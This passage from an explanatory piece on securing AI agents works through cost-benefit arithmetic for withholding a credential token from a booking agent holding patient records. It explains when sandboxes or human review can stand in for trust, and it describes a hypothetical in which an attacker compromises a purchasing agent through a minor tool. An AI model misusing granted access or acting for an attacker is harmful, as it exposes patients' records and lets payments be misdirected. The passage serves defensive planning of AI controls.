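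The booking team can roughly estimate whether its precautions are worthwhile. Suppose the agent runs 10,000 sessions a year, and in 500 of them a developer spends ten minutes fetching something the copied logs left out. At $100 an hour, withholding the token costs about $8,300 a year. If losing the patients' records would cost $2 million, the precaution pays for itself as long as the agent would misuse the token in more than one session in 2.4 million. The team doesn't know the true rate, but it can hardly be confident that the rate is lower.

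If the token opened only a test system with invented patients, and a disaster there would cost $20,000, the precaution would save money only if misuse occurred in more than one session in 24,000. At the earlier illustrative rate of one in 100,000, the team would do better to leave the token in place and keep a backup.

A threat model can reasonably make a weaker assumption about the agent when the worst outcome is minor and reversible. This is the case when Anthropic's chat product runs code, because it does so in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers with no access to the user's files. An agent that only suggests commands also needs less containment, if the person who runs them understands them. The owner doesn't have to trust the model in either case, because the container or the person reviewing the commands limits the harm it can do.

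An agent's good record is a weaker reason to relax controls. A thousand sessions without misuse are compatible with a misuse rate of up to about one in 330, and a new model may behave differently. The record also applies only to the access the agent had at the time. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on this agent, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains its power to change contracts and approve payments. Reviewing the agent's permissions again after other agents began to rely on it could have caught the problem.
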